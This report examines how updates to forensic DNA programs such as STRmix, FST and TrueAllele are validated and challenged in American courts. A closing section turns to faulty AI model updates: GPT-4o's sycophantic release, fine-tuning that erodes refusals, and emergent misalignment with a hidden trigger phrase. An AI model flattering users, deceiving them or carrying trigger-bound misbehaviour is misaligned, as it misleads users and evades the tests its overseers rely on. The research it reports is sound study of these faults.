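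Bright and colleagues conclude that validation of older versions still applies to newer ones, except for the unusual samples that the changes targeted and samples that the program previously could not interpret. Their results support this for most mixtures. But in some of the exceptions the program excluded a real contributor outright, and an analyst may not know in advance that a case depends on one small peak.

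### Small effects, or only the effects that were found?

The developers' case rests on the known faults being small. They say that none affected a conviction, and that years of use by many laboratories make it likely that any remaining errors are very small and in rarely used code. Most of the published comparisons show changes of less than a factor of ten, but whether a change is small is partly a matter of judgment. STRmix (2017) tested one of the three corrections in version 2.4.08 with 85 calculations, and 40 gave a different LR. The largest change was from 114 to 0.2, under conditions chosen to make the difference as big as possible. The developers regard both values as uninformative, but on the scale New York used for FST, 114 would have been strong support for the prosecution and 0.2 would have favoured the defence. The people compared had contributed to the mixture, so the corrected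 program gave the more misleading answer, and a test that scored only inclusions and exclusions would have given the faulty version a better score.

Critics are more concerned with how the faults reached users. Sellitti and Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, argued for a New Jersey defendant that testing should catch errors before users do. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix in the case, 2.5.11 and 2.8.0, and the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude the results. The lawyers' software experts said that the developers' reports described more errors than the list did, and that "miscode" is not a software engineering term, which makes it unclear what the list leaves out. Sellitti and Lerer also raised a problem with incentives, because the customers are police and prosecutors but the flaws harm defendants.

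The developers reply that outsiders had inspected the code three times by 2021 without finding a fault that affected performance. Some of the faults now on the list were in the code during those inspections, so the inspections are weak evidence about whether others remain. They may also be weak evidence about how well code review works, because the two experts who read the code in the New Jersey case could not run it step by step.

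The critics are right that the list cannot show how many faults there are. It includes only faults that developers or users noticed and the developers chose to publish, and a wrong but plausible LR is the least likely to be noticed. Gaps in the list are not evidence that the known faults were larger than the tests found. The separate recalculations could also detect errors too small for anyone to notice in a final LR.

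STRmix did far better on disclosure than FST, whose dropped loci came to light only after a court order. A defendant whose report names a STRmix version can look up the faults listed for that version and the conditions that trigger them, and can ask for a recalculation. But a laboratory can keep using an old version after a correction is published. The police laboratory in San Diego was still using version 2.4.06 on cases when version 2.6 came out, according to the San Diego Police Department's *STRmix v2.6 validation and performance check* (2019). The developers had already corrected three faults in version 2.4.08.

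## When must DNA software be validated again?

An American crime laboratory that takes part in the national DNA database must validate its DNA software again after a major revision, under Standard 8.5 of the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards. After a minor revision, it only needs to test that the program still works. The laboratory decides whether a revision is major or minor. The current edition of the standards took effect on July 1, 2025. According to the FBI (2025), equivalent measures can also meet a standard if the accreditation process finds them sufficient.

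The standards divide validation into two rounds. Developmental validation, usually done by the developer, shows whether a new method works and what its known limits are. In internal validation, each laboratory tests the method on samples that resemble its own casework and bases its procedures on the results. A laboratory can rely on someone else's developmental validation, but it has to do the internal validation itself. After an update, the laboratory usually has to decide how much of its internal validation to repeat.

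### What the FBI rules require

SWGDAM advises the FBI on these standards, and the guidance document that SWGDAM provides on its website describes the tests a laboratory can use:

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The program does its task as expected | A calculation matches one done by hand |
| Reliability | The program runs in the laboratory's own environment | Several people use it at once over a network |
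| Accuracy and precision | Numerical results are correct and repeatable | A match probability |
| Sensitivity | The upper and lower limits of the program | The largest number of contributors it can handle |
| Specificity | Results are reliable across many kinds of sample | Contributors and non-contributors both get sound results |
| Regression | Functions that worked before the change still work | Old data give concordant results in the new version |

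Despite its name, reliability testing covers networks and users and has little to do with whether the answers can be trusted. Regression testing resembles functional testing but covers the functions that the modification did not directly touch. A laboratory can do it by running the same cases through the old and new versions. According to the guidance, no laboratory can check every function this way, so laboratories should concentrate on the critical ones. The guidance does not specify how closely the two versions must agree. This leaves much to the judgment of laboratories that use STRmix, because its LRs vary from run to run even when the version is unchanged.

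The guidance's examples of major revisions include changes to any algorithm or statistical equation, to data reports, or to the way the program exports results. Its examples of minor revisions include cosmetic changes, better printing and the removal of false error messages. By these examples, New York's 2011 change to FST would be major, although the laboratory decided at the time that the change did not affect the program's methodology.

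The validation rules also depend on which modules a laboratory uses. A laboratory need not validate a module it never uses, and an update to that module counts as minor, but it must validate the module before starting to use it. This is sensible for the laboratory whose update includes a database search, as long as somebody notices when an analyst first runs a search.

SWGDAM's 2026 validation guidelines state the same division more explicitly. Validation after a major revision must include functional, reliability and regression testing, along with studies of accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity where they apply. A minor revision, which does not change the analysis, interpretation or calculations, needs at least a functional test. The guidelines also advise laboratories to require written documentation from the developer, such as release notes, explaining the purpose and scope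 of each modification. The FBI guidance mentions release notes only as a possible aid to classifying a revision.

The 2026 text is still a draft. Its effective date is blank, and in November 2026 SWGDAM's *Guideline Documents* still listed the 2016 validation guidelines and the 2015 guidelines on probabilistic genotyping. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator describes the 2015 guidelines as "very general". Even when the new text is final, the FBI standards will take precedence wherever the two conflict.

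A separate draft, SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, is meant to help laboratories design validation experiments for programs like STRmix. Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, objected that the proposal centres on the problems of validating STRmix and does not discuss other approaches. Perlin is chief scientist of Cybergenetics, which makes the rival program TrueAllele, so he has a commercial interest.

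### Where other rules disagree

The AAFS Standards Board, a body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, published the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as Standard 018. Under this standard, the laboratory decides whether a change needs a validation or a "performance check". A performance check is a functional test done after a minor change. Where possible, it includes comparing the new version with an earlier validated one on the same data. The term is confusing because the SWGDAM draft uses it for a test of laboratory instruments, due at least once a year for the critical ones.

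The two sets of rules treat some ordinary changes differently:

| Change | FBI guidance | Standard 018 |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for output reports | Major, if it modifies data reports | Minor, needing a performance check |
| Improved screen display | Minor, needing a functional test | No test, if the laboratory documents why |
| Operating system patch | Outside the rules, if compatible with the software | Needs an evaluation if it may affect results |

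Sensitivity has different meanings in the FBI guidance and Standard 018. In the FBI guidance, a sensitivity study is meant to find the limits of the software, while in Standard 018 it measures how well the program supports the presence of a known contributor. A laboratory could do one kind of study thoroughly without doing the other.

Recommendations differ more sharply on whether a new version needs validation. Coble and colleagues, writing for the International Society for Forensic Genetics in 2016, recommended that developers validate every version and build independently. Under Standard 018, a new version or build number alone does not require a laboratory to do further validation, and the laboratory must base its decision on the developer's list of documented changes. Both recommendations can be followed, since one is for developers and the other for laboratories, but a laboratory can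 safely rely on Standard 018 only if the developer has validated every version and build as Coble and colleagues recommended.

Several people raised this weakness while the board was drafting the standard. In the AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, a record of comments on a draft from November 2018, one commenter wrote that it was still unclear when a change required validation. The examples seemed contradictory to the commenter, who noted that a new visual display might need no check while a reformatted report did, and asked for a functional test after every change. The working group replied that the section was clear enough and did not change it.

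The earlier comment record for the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard 018* has similar exchanges. One commenter wanted the source code open to inspection whenever a modification affected results. The board rejected this as outside the document's scope and a possible breach of intellectual property law. Another asked that someone independent of both the developer and the laboratory also carry out developmental validation. The board answered "Comment Accepted", but the published standard still allows the developer to do it alone. A third warned that laboratories could meet the standard with wholly inadequate studies, but the board called the comment non-actionable because it gave no specifics.

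The standard is now being revised. The board announced the work in September 2025, according to OSAC (2025), the federal programme that keeps a registry of forensic standards. The new edition's stated scope includes validating the software as well as developing and verifying a laboratory's casework protocol.

### Five validation reports under Standard 018

A later paper, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), provides a rough test of the third commenter's warning. It examined five internal validation reports on STRmix from a public repository run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. The reports, which total more than 280 pages, came from New York (versions 2.4 and 2.7), Colorado (2.5), Palm Beach County in Florida (2.6.2) and Maryland (2.9.1).

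The team first checked whether each report could meet the standard when read as permissively as possible. Jin took every sentence about internal validation that contained the word "shall" and looked for a passage in each report that would satisfy it. For instance, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of variability, and a report met this if it described tests on at least two samples that captured one source of variability. The team then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an official factsheet, and compared them with what the laboratories had done.

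All five reports could meet the standard. Three of them predate it, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it, which suggests that the standard required little that laboratories weren't already doing. One laboratory's *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, on the website of the Texas Forensic Science Commission, also suggests this, because it states that the existing developmental and internal validations met every requirement.

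The reports did much less well against the standard's goals. Most seriously, none used the observed errors to limit the kinds of sample analysts may use the software on. New York's report on 2.7 did set a range of LRs, from 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would present as inconclusive. The same laboratory had called an LR of 500 strong support under FST. The range protects a defendant from a weak false inclusion, but not from the more dangerous kind, a false inclusion with a very large LR.

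The laboratories also rarely decided in advance what would count as a good result. Maryland found that up to 1.3 per cent of results for non-contributors were false inclusions and up to 16 per cent of results for true contributors were false exclusions. Its report called this performance "as expected", but that is hard to judge without a threshold set beforehand.

Two of the reports also left out a main source of error, the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. Analysts have to make this estimate in casework, but Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number in their tests of sensitivity and specificity. New York used its analysts' estimates when it validated version 2.7. The estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which caused the program to miss several true contributors. The laboratory also argued that a trained analyst would notice and correct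 certain odd results, but it had not tested this.

The amount of testing varied widely:

| Test set | Maryland, 2.9.1 | New York, 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person mixtures (sensitivity and specificity) | 30 | 169 |
| Five-person mixtures (sensitivity and specificity) | 17 | 40 |
| Samples in the precision study | 1 | 8 |

Neither laboratory explained why its numbers were sufficient. The reports also gave outsiders little to check. New York's report on version 2.4, for example, plotted the LRs for non-contributors without listing their values, although several were false inclusions. Colorado's report begins with a memo stating that STRmix's developer, ESR, had submitted the summary and data files, so it is unclear how much of the internal validation the laboratory did itself.

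The finding that all five reports could comply depends on the permissive reading. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it weak evidence of what an accreditation auditor would accept, though it is good evidence of what the wording allows. Five reports are also a small sample, since STRmix's developers say 91 American laboratories use the software, and laboratories that publish their reports may differ from those that do not. Two of the five researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams (who found the dropped-locus function in FST), often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software.

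A false inclusion need not be a software fault, because a correctly calculated LR will sometimes exceed 1 for a person who did not contribute, especially one who shares many alleles with somebody who did. Jin and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that New York described false inclusions as "not a failure of STRmix". The objection that the laboratories set no limits still holds, because a laboratory that expects false inclusions in certain mixtures has more reason to decide which mixtures it will not interpret.

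### How laboratories have treated upgrades

One of the five reports shows how an old validation can replace part of a new one. Palm Beach had already validated STRmix 2.4 when it moved to 2.6.2. It used the developer's documentation to plan the new study, and left out behaviour it considered irrelevant. It suggested that the validation of 2.4 and the new tests of sensitivity and specificity were enough to cover precision, which is how much LRs vary when the same sample is run again. But version 2.6 had a new general model of stutter, and variation between runs depends on the model as well as on the random search. Palm Beach may have been right to assume that precision had not changed, but it could easily have checked with a few repeat runs.

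New York's laboratory did an internal validation of version 2.4.05, a performance check for 2.4.08 and another internal validation for 2.7. The performance check is questionable because version 2.4.08 corrected three faults that affected results, and the 2025 guidance classes a change to a calculation as a major revision. New York did not break that guidance, which came later. The laboratory could also have argued that the corrections only made the program follow its intended method, but it had measured its error rates and limits on the uncorrected version.

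San Diego's police laboratory upgraded from version 2.4.06 to 2.6 and called its report both a validation and a performance check. The mixed label is reasonable for a release of that size. The change to the stutter model was a major revision by any of these rules, but varNOC, the function for an uncertain number of contributors, would have needed validation only if the laboratory meant to use it.

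A laboratory's written procedure may not specify which software version it uses. *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), a procedure in force since January 2026, lists the required software as STRmix "v2.7 or most current". This wording means the laboratory doesn't have to rewrite the document after each upgrade, but, like an alias for an AI model, it can refer to different versions over time. A defence expert would have to check the case file or the validation records to learn which version produced a result. Standard 018 requires laboratories to record the software settings for every analysis, but that clause doesn't mention the version.

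### Who decides that a change is minor?

The classification of revisions is partly circular. A revision is minor if it does not affect the analysis, the interpretation or the calculations. A laboratory can be confident of that only after testing, but it has to classify the revision to know which tests to run.

The decision to treat a revision as major or minor rests mostly on the developer's list of changes. That list is good evidence of what the developer meant to change, but it can't include accidental changes, and at least six of the fifteen faults on STRmix's public list arrived with an update. The number overflow came back when the developers made the code more efficient, which is the kind of change that would make a revision look minor. The same release also began to model a new kind of stutter, so it would have been a major revision under today's rules anyway. A smaller release with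 only the efficiency change might have needed only a functional test.

The main flaw in the two-way split is that the rules require regression testing, which is designed to find unexpected side effects, only for revisions that someone already expects to matter. Classifying a revision as minor also reduces oversight. Under the FBI guidance, the laboratory's technical leader must review and approve a validation, but not the functional test for a minor revision, unless the laboratory chooses to require it. No outside body has to approve the classification.

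Laboratories have a practical reason to classify updates as minor, because internal validation can be "time consuming and laborious", in the words of SWGDAM's draft. That burden is also the best argument for having a minor category. If every correction required a full validation, laboratories would put off installing them and keep using versions with known faults, as San Diego did with 2.4.06. A regression test after every update would be a reasonable compromise. It needs no new DNA samples, since the laboratory can run its stored validation data through the new version and compare the results with the old ones.

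How many samples this would take depends on how rare the problem is. None of the American rules sets a minimum. The AAFS Standards Board rejected one on the ground that the right number varies with the test, the settings and the samples a laboratory intends to interpret. That is fair, but simple arithmetic still gives some idea of what a small check can find. If a change affects a share p of samples, the chance that a random set of n samples includes at least one of them is:

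1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

New York's change to FST affected 23.7 per cent of the validation mixtures, so a check of twelve similar mixtures had a 96 per cent chance of including an affected one, as the laboratory's own check did. The Queensland fault in STRmix was much rarer, affecting at least 15 of about 17,000 calculations in South Australia. At a rate of 15 in 17,000, a check of twelve samples would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected one, and a laboratory would have needed to check about 3,400 samples for a 95 per cent chance.

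No laboratory will test 3,400 mixtures after each update, so finding rare faults depends more on which samples it picks than on how many. The developer's list of changes can help the laboratory choose conditions that a random set would miss. For example, a tester who knew that version 2.3.07 of STRmix sorted contributors by amount of DNA would have had good reason to try mixtures in which contributors had nearly equal amounts, because the contributor-ordering fault was most likely to appear there.

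## What have courts required before trusting DNA software?

A laboratory can classify an update as minor without outside approval, so a criminal court is often the first place where anyone with an opposing interest examines that decision. American judges use two main tests to decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Both are older than probabilistic genotyping, and neither requires the judge to ask which version of a program produced a result.

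### Why judges tend to approve a program by name

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal case, and New York still uses it. In *People v Williams* (2020), Judge Fahey of the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, explained that the side offering the evidence must show that scientists in the field generally accept the method as reliable "when properly performed". Acceptance need not be unanimous. A trial judge can hear expert witnesses at a Frye hearing, or skip the hearing and rely on a sound earlier ruling.

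The newer test comes from the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and requires the judge to assess reliability directly. The judge mainly considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, whether scientists have published and reviewed work on it, and whether they generally accept it. Federal courts use this test, and New Jersey adopted a similar one for criminal cases in 2023.

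A judge could apply either test to a single version. But the evidence consists mostly of journal articles, official approvals and other courts' rulings, which tend to treat a program as one thing over many years. TrueAllele, made by Perlin's company Cybergenetics, is an example. DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, upheld a finding that scientists generally accept TrueAllele, partly because it had undergone about 25 validation studies. Perlin had testified that the program had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999, and that his team "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. In a separate opinion, Judge Rivera pointed out that only one of his published studies identified the version tested. Although a reader could not confirm it from the studies, the missing version numbers may matter little, because Cybergenetics stated in a 2020 court filing that version 25 dates from 2009,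 and six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in evidence appeared in 2011 or later.

Daubert makes it easier for a lawyer to object about versions, because an error rate describes the version that was tested. Even so, later courts cite Daubert rulings by program rather than by version. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a gun case, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result. A year later, DiFiore cited the decision as showing that STRmix is generally accepted, without mentioning a version.

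### Opposite rulings on FST

In *People v. Collins* (2015), Judge Mark Dwyer granted two Brooklyn defendants' request to exclude results from FST, New York's own program, after a long Frye hearing. He excluded FST again in three gun cases in October 2017 and published his reasons in *People v. Thompson* (2019). Dwyer saw his task as "counting scientists' votes", and scientists disagreed on at least seven points. For example, FST estimated drop-out from the total quantity of DNA in a sample, while nearly all other programs used peak heights. The laboratory had also based its calculations for Asian people on DNA from three individuals.

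The seven points did not include the dropped loci, which outsiders still did not know about in 2015. The 2019 opinion does not mention the dropped loci either. It still describes FST as a black box that outsiders could not test, although the code had been public for almost two years.

Two of the three gun cases allowed a comparison between programs. In one, FST had given an LR of 52.4 million on the assumption of three contributors. When the laboratory reanalysed the sample for STRmix, it counted four, which Dwyer understood to be too many for either program. In the other, the count went from two to three and the LR rose from 172 million by many orders of magnitude. These comparisons reveal little about either program's code, because the number of contributors also changed. Dwyer objected that a jury would have heard one LR and nothing about the chance that the analyst had miscounted.

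Most New York judges disagreed with him and admitted FST, often citing one another. In *Williams*, the Court of Appeals held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse a hearing. FST's only developer was also its only user, which Fahey called "an invitation to bias", and approval by the state's DNA Subcommittee could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community. The court reached the same result in *People v Foster-Bey* (2020), where the trial judge had deferred completely to an earlier ruling also made without a hearing. Neither decision ruled FST inadmissible. The legal blog post *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) stresses that the error was skipping the hearing. Williams's conviction stood because the other evidence against him was overwhelming.

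The 2011 rewrite of FST could not help Williams on appeal, because appeal judges must assess such a ruling on what scientists knew when the trial judge made it. Yet the rewrite probably affected his case. DiFiore's separate opinion in *Williams* dated his first FST report to July 2011, by which time the laboratory had added the function. DiFiore raised a different mismatch between validation and use, noting that one sample contained 17.2 picograms of DNA, while the laboratory seemed to have validated its method for such mixtures only down to 25 picograms.

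Chun (2023), in *People v Burrus*, dealt with the rewrite directly. The case concerned a killing in 1980, and FST had calculated an LR of 476 million for DNA found under the victim's fingernail. The defence asked Chun to exclude the result. The hearing ran from February to November 2022. The defence witnesses included Adams and Matthews, and the prosecution's included Buckleton.

According to the testimony, the laboratory found a case with a negative LR, which is mathematically impossible, the day after FST went into use. A programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code, so the program had applied the wrong drop-out rates to some quantities of DNA. The laboratory restored the earlier code, and Mitchell, one of FST's inventors, then added the 0.97 rule to prevent negative LRs. The program therefore seems to have differed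 from the validated version when it went into use in April 2011, because of an edit made alongside changes that the FBI's guidance would now class as minor.

Besides the comparison of twelve samples, the laboratory's performance check included a run against 1,246 non-contributor profiles. That run would have revealed a sharp rise in false inclusions, but it might have missed the kind of change that Matthews and colleagues found, in which the total stayed the same but came from different comparisons.

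Chun admitted the evidence. He treated the objections to the 0.97 rule as matters of weight, so the defence could put them to the jury but not use them to keep the result out. Buckleton had testified that the rule affected prosecution and defence about equally, and that comments in the code explained it clearly. The second point is only partly right, because the comment misdescribed the function and no defence expert could read it before 2016. Chun also recounted that a complaint defence lawyers made in 2017 went to the state commission and then to the DNA Subcommittee, which reviewed the laboratory's validation and performance checks and found no merit in the complaint.

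Dwyer and Chun both applied the Frye test but disagreed about what a scientific dispute means. For Dwyer, serious disagreement among qualified experts showed that a method was not generally accepted, whoever was right. Chun heard a similar disagreement and concluded that the prosecution's experts had answered the defence's. Dwyer's approach is closer to the wording of Frye, although it could let a few determined critics keep out a sound method. In 2022, a New Jersey appeals court sided with Dwyer, finding that the Subcommittee's approval was not enough for a program that one laboratory used. Chun later declined to follow that ruling. The disagreement still matters to defendants because a laboratory official testified that FST remained available for samples copied with an older chemical kit. The laboratory chose to adopt STRmix rather than revalidate FST for the newer kit.

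### Can a laboratory borrow another's validation?

The State Police laboratory tested fingernail scrapings from the victim of a murder in northern New York. It could neither include nor exclude the defendant, Oral Nicholas Hillary, as a contributor to the DNA, and TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result. At the prosecutors' request, the laboratory sent its data to ESR in New Zealand, and Buckleton analysed them with STRmix. In *People v. Hillary* (Catena, 2016), the defence asked the court to exclude the STRmix result.

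STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory producing the data. The State Police laboratory had never validated STRmix, so Buckleton had to assemble them himself. He used the laboratory's stutter data, which he said "did not serve the purpose". He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have favoured Hillary. He told the court that this was not best practice, and that he relied on the program's tolerance of slight inaccuracies. The STRmix developers' account, *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, describes the settings as reasonable ones taken from American laboratories that used the same chemical kit under the same conditions.

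Catena first found that STRmix satisfied Frye. The prosecution then had to lay a foundation by showing that its experts had properly carried out the accepted technique in this case, which it could not do without internal validation. ESR had validated STRmix internally, but only for data that ESR had generated, so Catena excluded the result. He confirmed the decision two weeks later in *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016), after prosecutors complained that they had had no chance to address the point.

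In a Frye state, a lawyer would naturally object to an unvalidated version at the foundation stage. The lawyer can concede that scientists accept STRmix and still ask whether the laboratory validated the release it ran. But Hillary's was an easy case, because the prosecution admitted that there was no internal validation. A laboratory that validated version 2.4, ran a short check on 2.4.08 and then used 2.4.08 on casework would have a much better answer to the objection. The Hillary ruling also came from a county court, so it does not bind other judges.

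### Two versions in one case

In the prosecution of Paul Caneiro for four murders in New Jersey, the courts had to decide whether a hearing on STRmix should cover two versions of the software. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, had analysed most of the samples with version 2.5.11. Three years later, in September 2023, the State Police laboratory reported on two more samples using version 2.8.0. The defence experts had prepared to discuss only the older version, and the defence asked for a postponement so that the hearing could cover both. The trial judge refused, but in March 2024 the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision and directed that the hearing include version 2.8.0 (Lemieux, 2025, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*). The experts then reviewed the source code again, under a new protective order.

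After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the results from both versions. He found STRmix reliable in general, as each laboratory had implemented it, and as applied to the samples. The difference between versions mattered mainly to the second finding, since each laboratory had validated the release it used. The defence's computer scientists had argued that STRmix needed a comprehensive independent review, but Lemieux objected that none of them had completed one.

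In 2018, after Casey Wilson's trial, a New York appeals court sent his case back for a hearing. In *People v. Wilson* (2019), Chemung County Court identified the software by date instead of version number, considering TrueAllele "as it was" when an analyst tested a pair of gloves in 2013. Cybergenetics lists the outcome as a ruling in its favour. The court was right to consider the software as of the test date, because a later improvement cannot make an earlier result reliable. Testing that reliability by experiment is hard if the developer discards old versions, although TrueAllele was still at version 25 by Cybergenetics' numbering.

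### Should the defence see the source code?

The New Jersey appeals court ordered Cybergenetics to produce TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence had wanted the code and related materials under a protective order. The company had offered an inspection in which the defence expert could take handwritten notes but not run the program, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, which filed a brief in the case.

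The court agreed with the defence. The judges wrote that source code is "a human-made set of instructions that may contain bugs, glitches and defects" (quoted in Associated Press, 2021), and that a trial judge could not reach an informed view of the software's reliability without it. In the judges' view, trade secret law protects companies from theft by competitors but does not entitle them to withhold relevant evidence from a defendant. New Jersey had already made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose its code in 2008. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled Source Code Novel Probabilistic Genotyping* reports that the judges also dismissed as a "house of cards" a line of decisions that had repeated one Pennsylvania ruling without examining it. Courts had upheld Cybergenetics' trade secret claims in more than ten earlier cases, according to Forensic Magazine's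 *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

New York's Court of Appeals ruled the other way a year later in *Wakefield*, another murder case. DiFiore held that the question at a Frye hearing is whether scientists accept the method, and that validation studies could answer it without the code. John Wakefield had also argued that the program was in effect a witness against him, which he had a constitutional right to confront. DiFiore replied that nobody can cross-examine source code, and that Perlin had testified in person. The decision was also partly procedural, because prosecutors did not possess the code and the defence had not filed a motion showing a particular need for it. The ruling therefore conflicts with *Pickett* less than it appears to, and Rivera noted that a New York court could order disclosure under a protective order in a future case.

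Cybergenetics set out the developers' side most fully in 2020, when it asked a Virginia court to reconsider an order to hand over the code. It said that more than thirty-five validation studies had tested TrueAllele without using the code, and that a leak would let competitors copy the program, which no court could undo. It also said that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. Finally, Cybergenetics argued that because the LR in the case was 180 quadrillion, the chance of a non-contributor scoring that high was at most one in 180 quadrillion. That bound depends on the program calculating the LR correctly from a sound model, which is what the defence wanted to check.

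The argument about reading time is stronger, but the evidence for it is mixed. Adams found FST's dropped-locus function only by reading the code. In Caneiro's case, defence experts spent three days with the code of version 2.5.11 and later reviewed version 2.8.0. Prosecutors told the court that these experts had found no faults that the developers had not already listed.

The developers are right that tests on known samples can show how well a program works without anyone reading its code. But outsiders had no copy of FST to test until the code became public. After reading the code, they still had to run the program to measure the function's effect. An inspection limited to handwritten notes, like the one Cybergenetics offered, would have let them read the code but not measure that effect.

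### What litigation brings out, and how late

Much of the most useful information in these cases, such as the accidental deletion in FST and the loss of TrueAllele's old versions, came from sworn testimony and would be unlikely to appear in a journal article. Courts can also compel a laboratory to produce any change logs and internal tests it kept. Adams testified in *Burrus* that he had seen no log of the changes to FST.

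How much courts learn about DNA software depends heavily on the defence's resources. Wakefield's lawyers called no expert and introduced no evidence at his Frye hearing, so the most important New York ruling on TrueAllele rests on a hearing with only prosecution witnesses. Caneiro's public defenders called five experts, and even then three years passed between their first motion and the decision.

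Many challenges end before anyone has tested the software. All five defendants in Dwyer's two FST rulings eventually pleaded guilty. Dwyer also knew of three cases in which other judges ordered hearings on FST and prosecutors then apparently stopped trying to use the results. Even when an appeals court agrees that a hearing was needed, the conviction may stand. In a 2022 memorandum, the New York Court of Appeals again held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing, and again upheld the conviction because of the other evidence.

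Chun ruled on the 0.97 rule twelve years after the laboratory added it. Protective orders can lengthen the delay for other defendants, as the one covering Adams's findings did.

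## What has gone wrong when AI models were updated?

Faulty updates to AI models are usually noticed much sooner than the change to FST was, because many people start using the new version at once and complain about it in public. Several developers have responded by explaining what they changed and why their tests missed the effect. These explanations are the best available evidence, although each company is describing its own mistake. Most of the failures made a product worse without making it dangerous, but developers use similar tests to decide whether a new version is safe.

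### Lost ability or changed habit?

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the first widely read study of the problem. They asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a set of composite numbers would have reversed the result. They had a similar objection to the coding test, where the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version added formatting marks around its code, and the study counted that as failure without checking whether the code itself worked.

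Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent. They put this down partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. This too is a change in behaviour, which can break a product as surely as a loss of ability can, but a safety evaluator needs to know which has happened. The June version answered 5 per cent of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21 per cent in March. A drop like that in a test of dangerous knowledge may only mean that the model refuses more often, and someone who gets round the refusals could learn as much as before.

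### Training: the sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, by the company's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

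The update changed the model's reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and gave no measurements to support it. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Coble and colleagues had warned of the same problem in DNA software when they asked developers to validate whole builds.

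Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its own experts talked to the model, and a small number of ChatGPT users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

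OpenAI released the update because the A/B results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like being agreed with. The new training signal also came from users' approval, so the test was not an independent check on it. The experts' unease was the only evidence from another source, and OpenAI gave it too little weight.

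OpenAI completed the release on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27 it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

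### How far a side effect can travel

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's safety behaviour even when the examples have nothing to do with safety. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests. The share it fully carried out rose from about 5 per cent before fine-tuning to more than 30 per cent after. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. Mixing safety examples into the training data made these increases smaller but did not eliminate them.

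In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found a stranger effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

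In two control experiments, fine-tuning had no such effect. One used secure code, and the other used the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code alone does not explain the result, and the apparent deception of the user seems to matter. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen little wrong.

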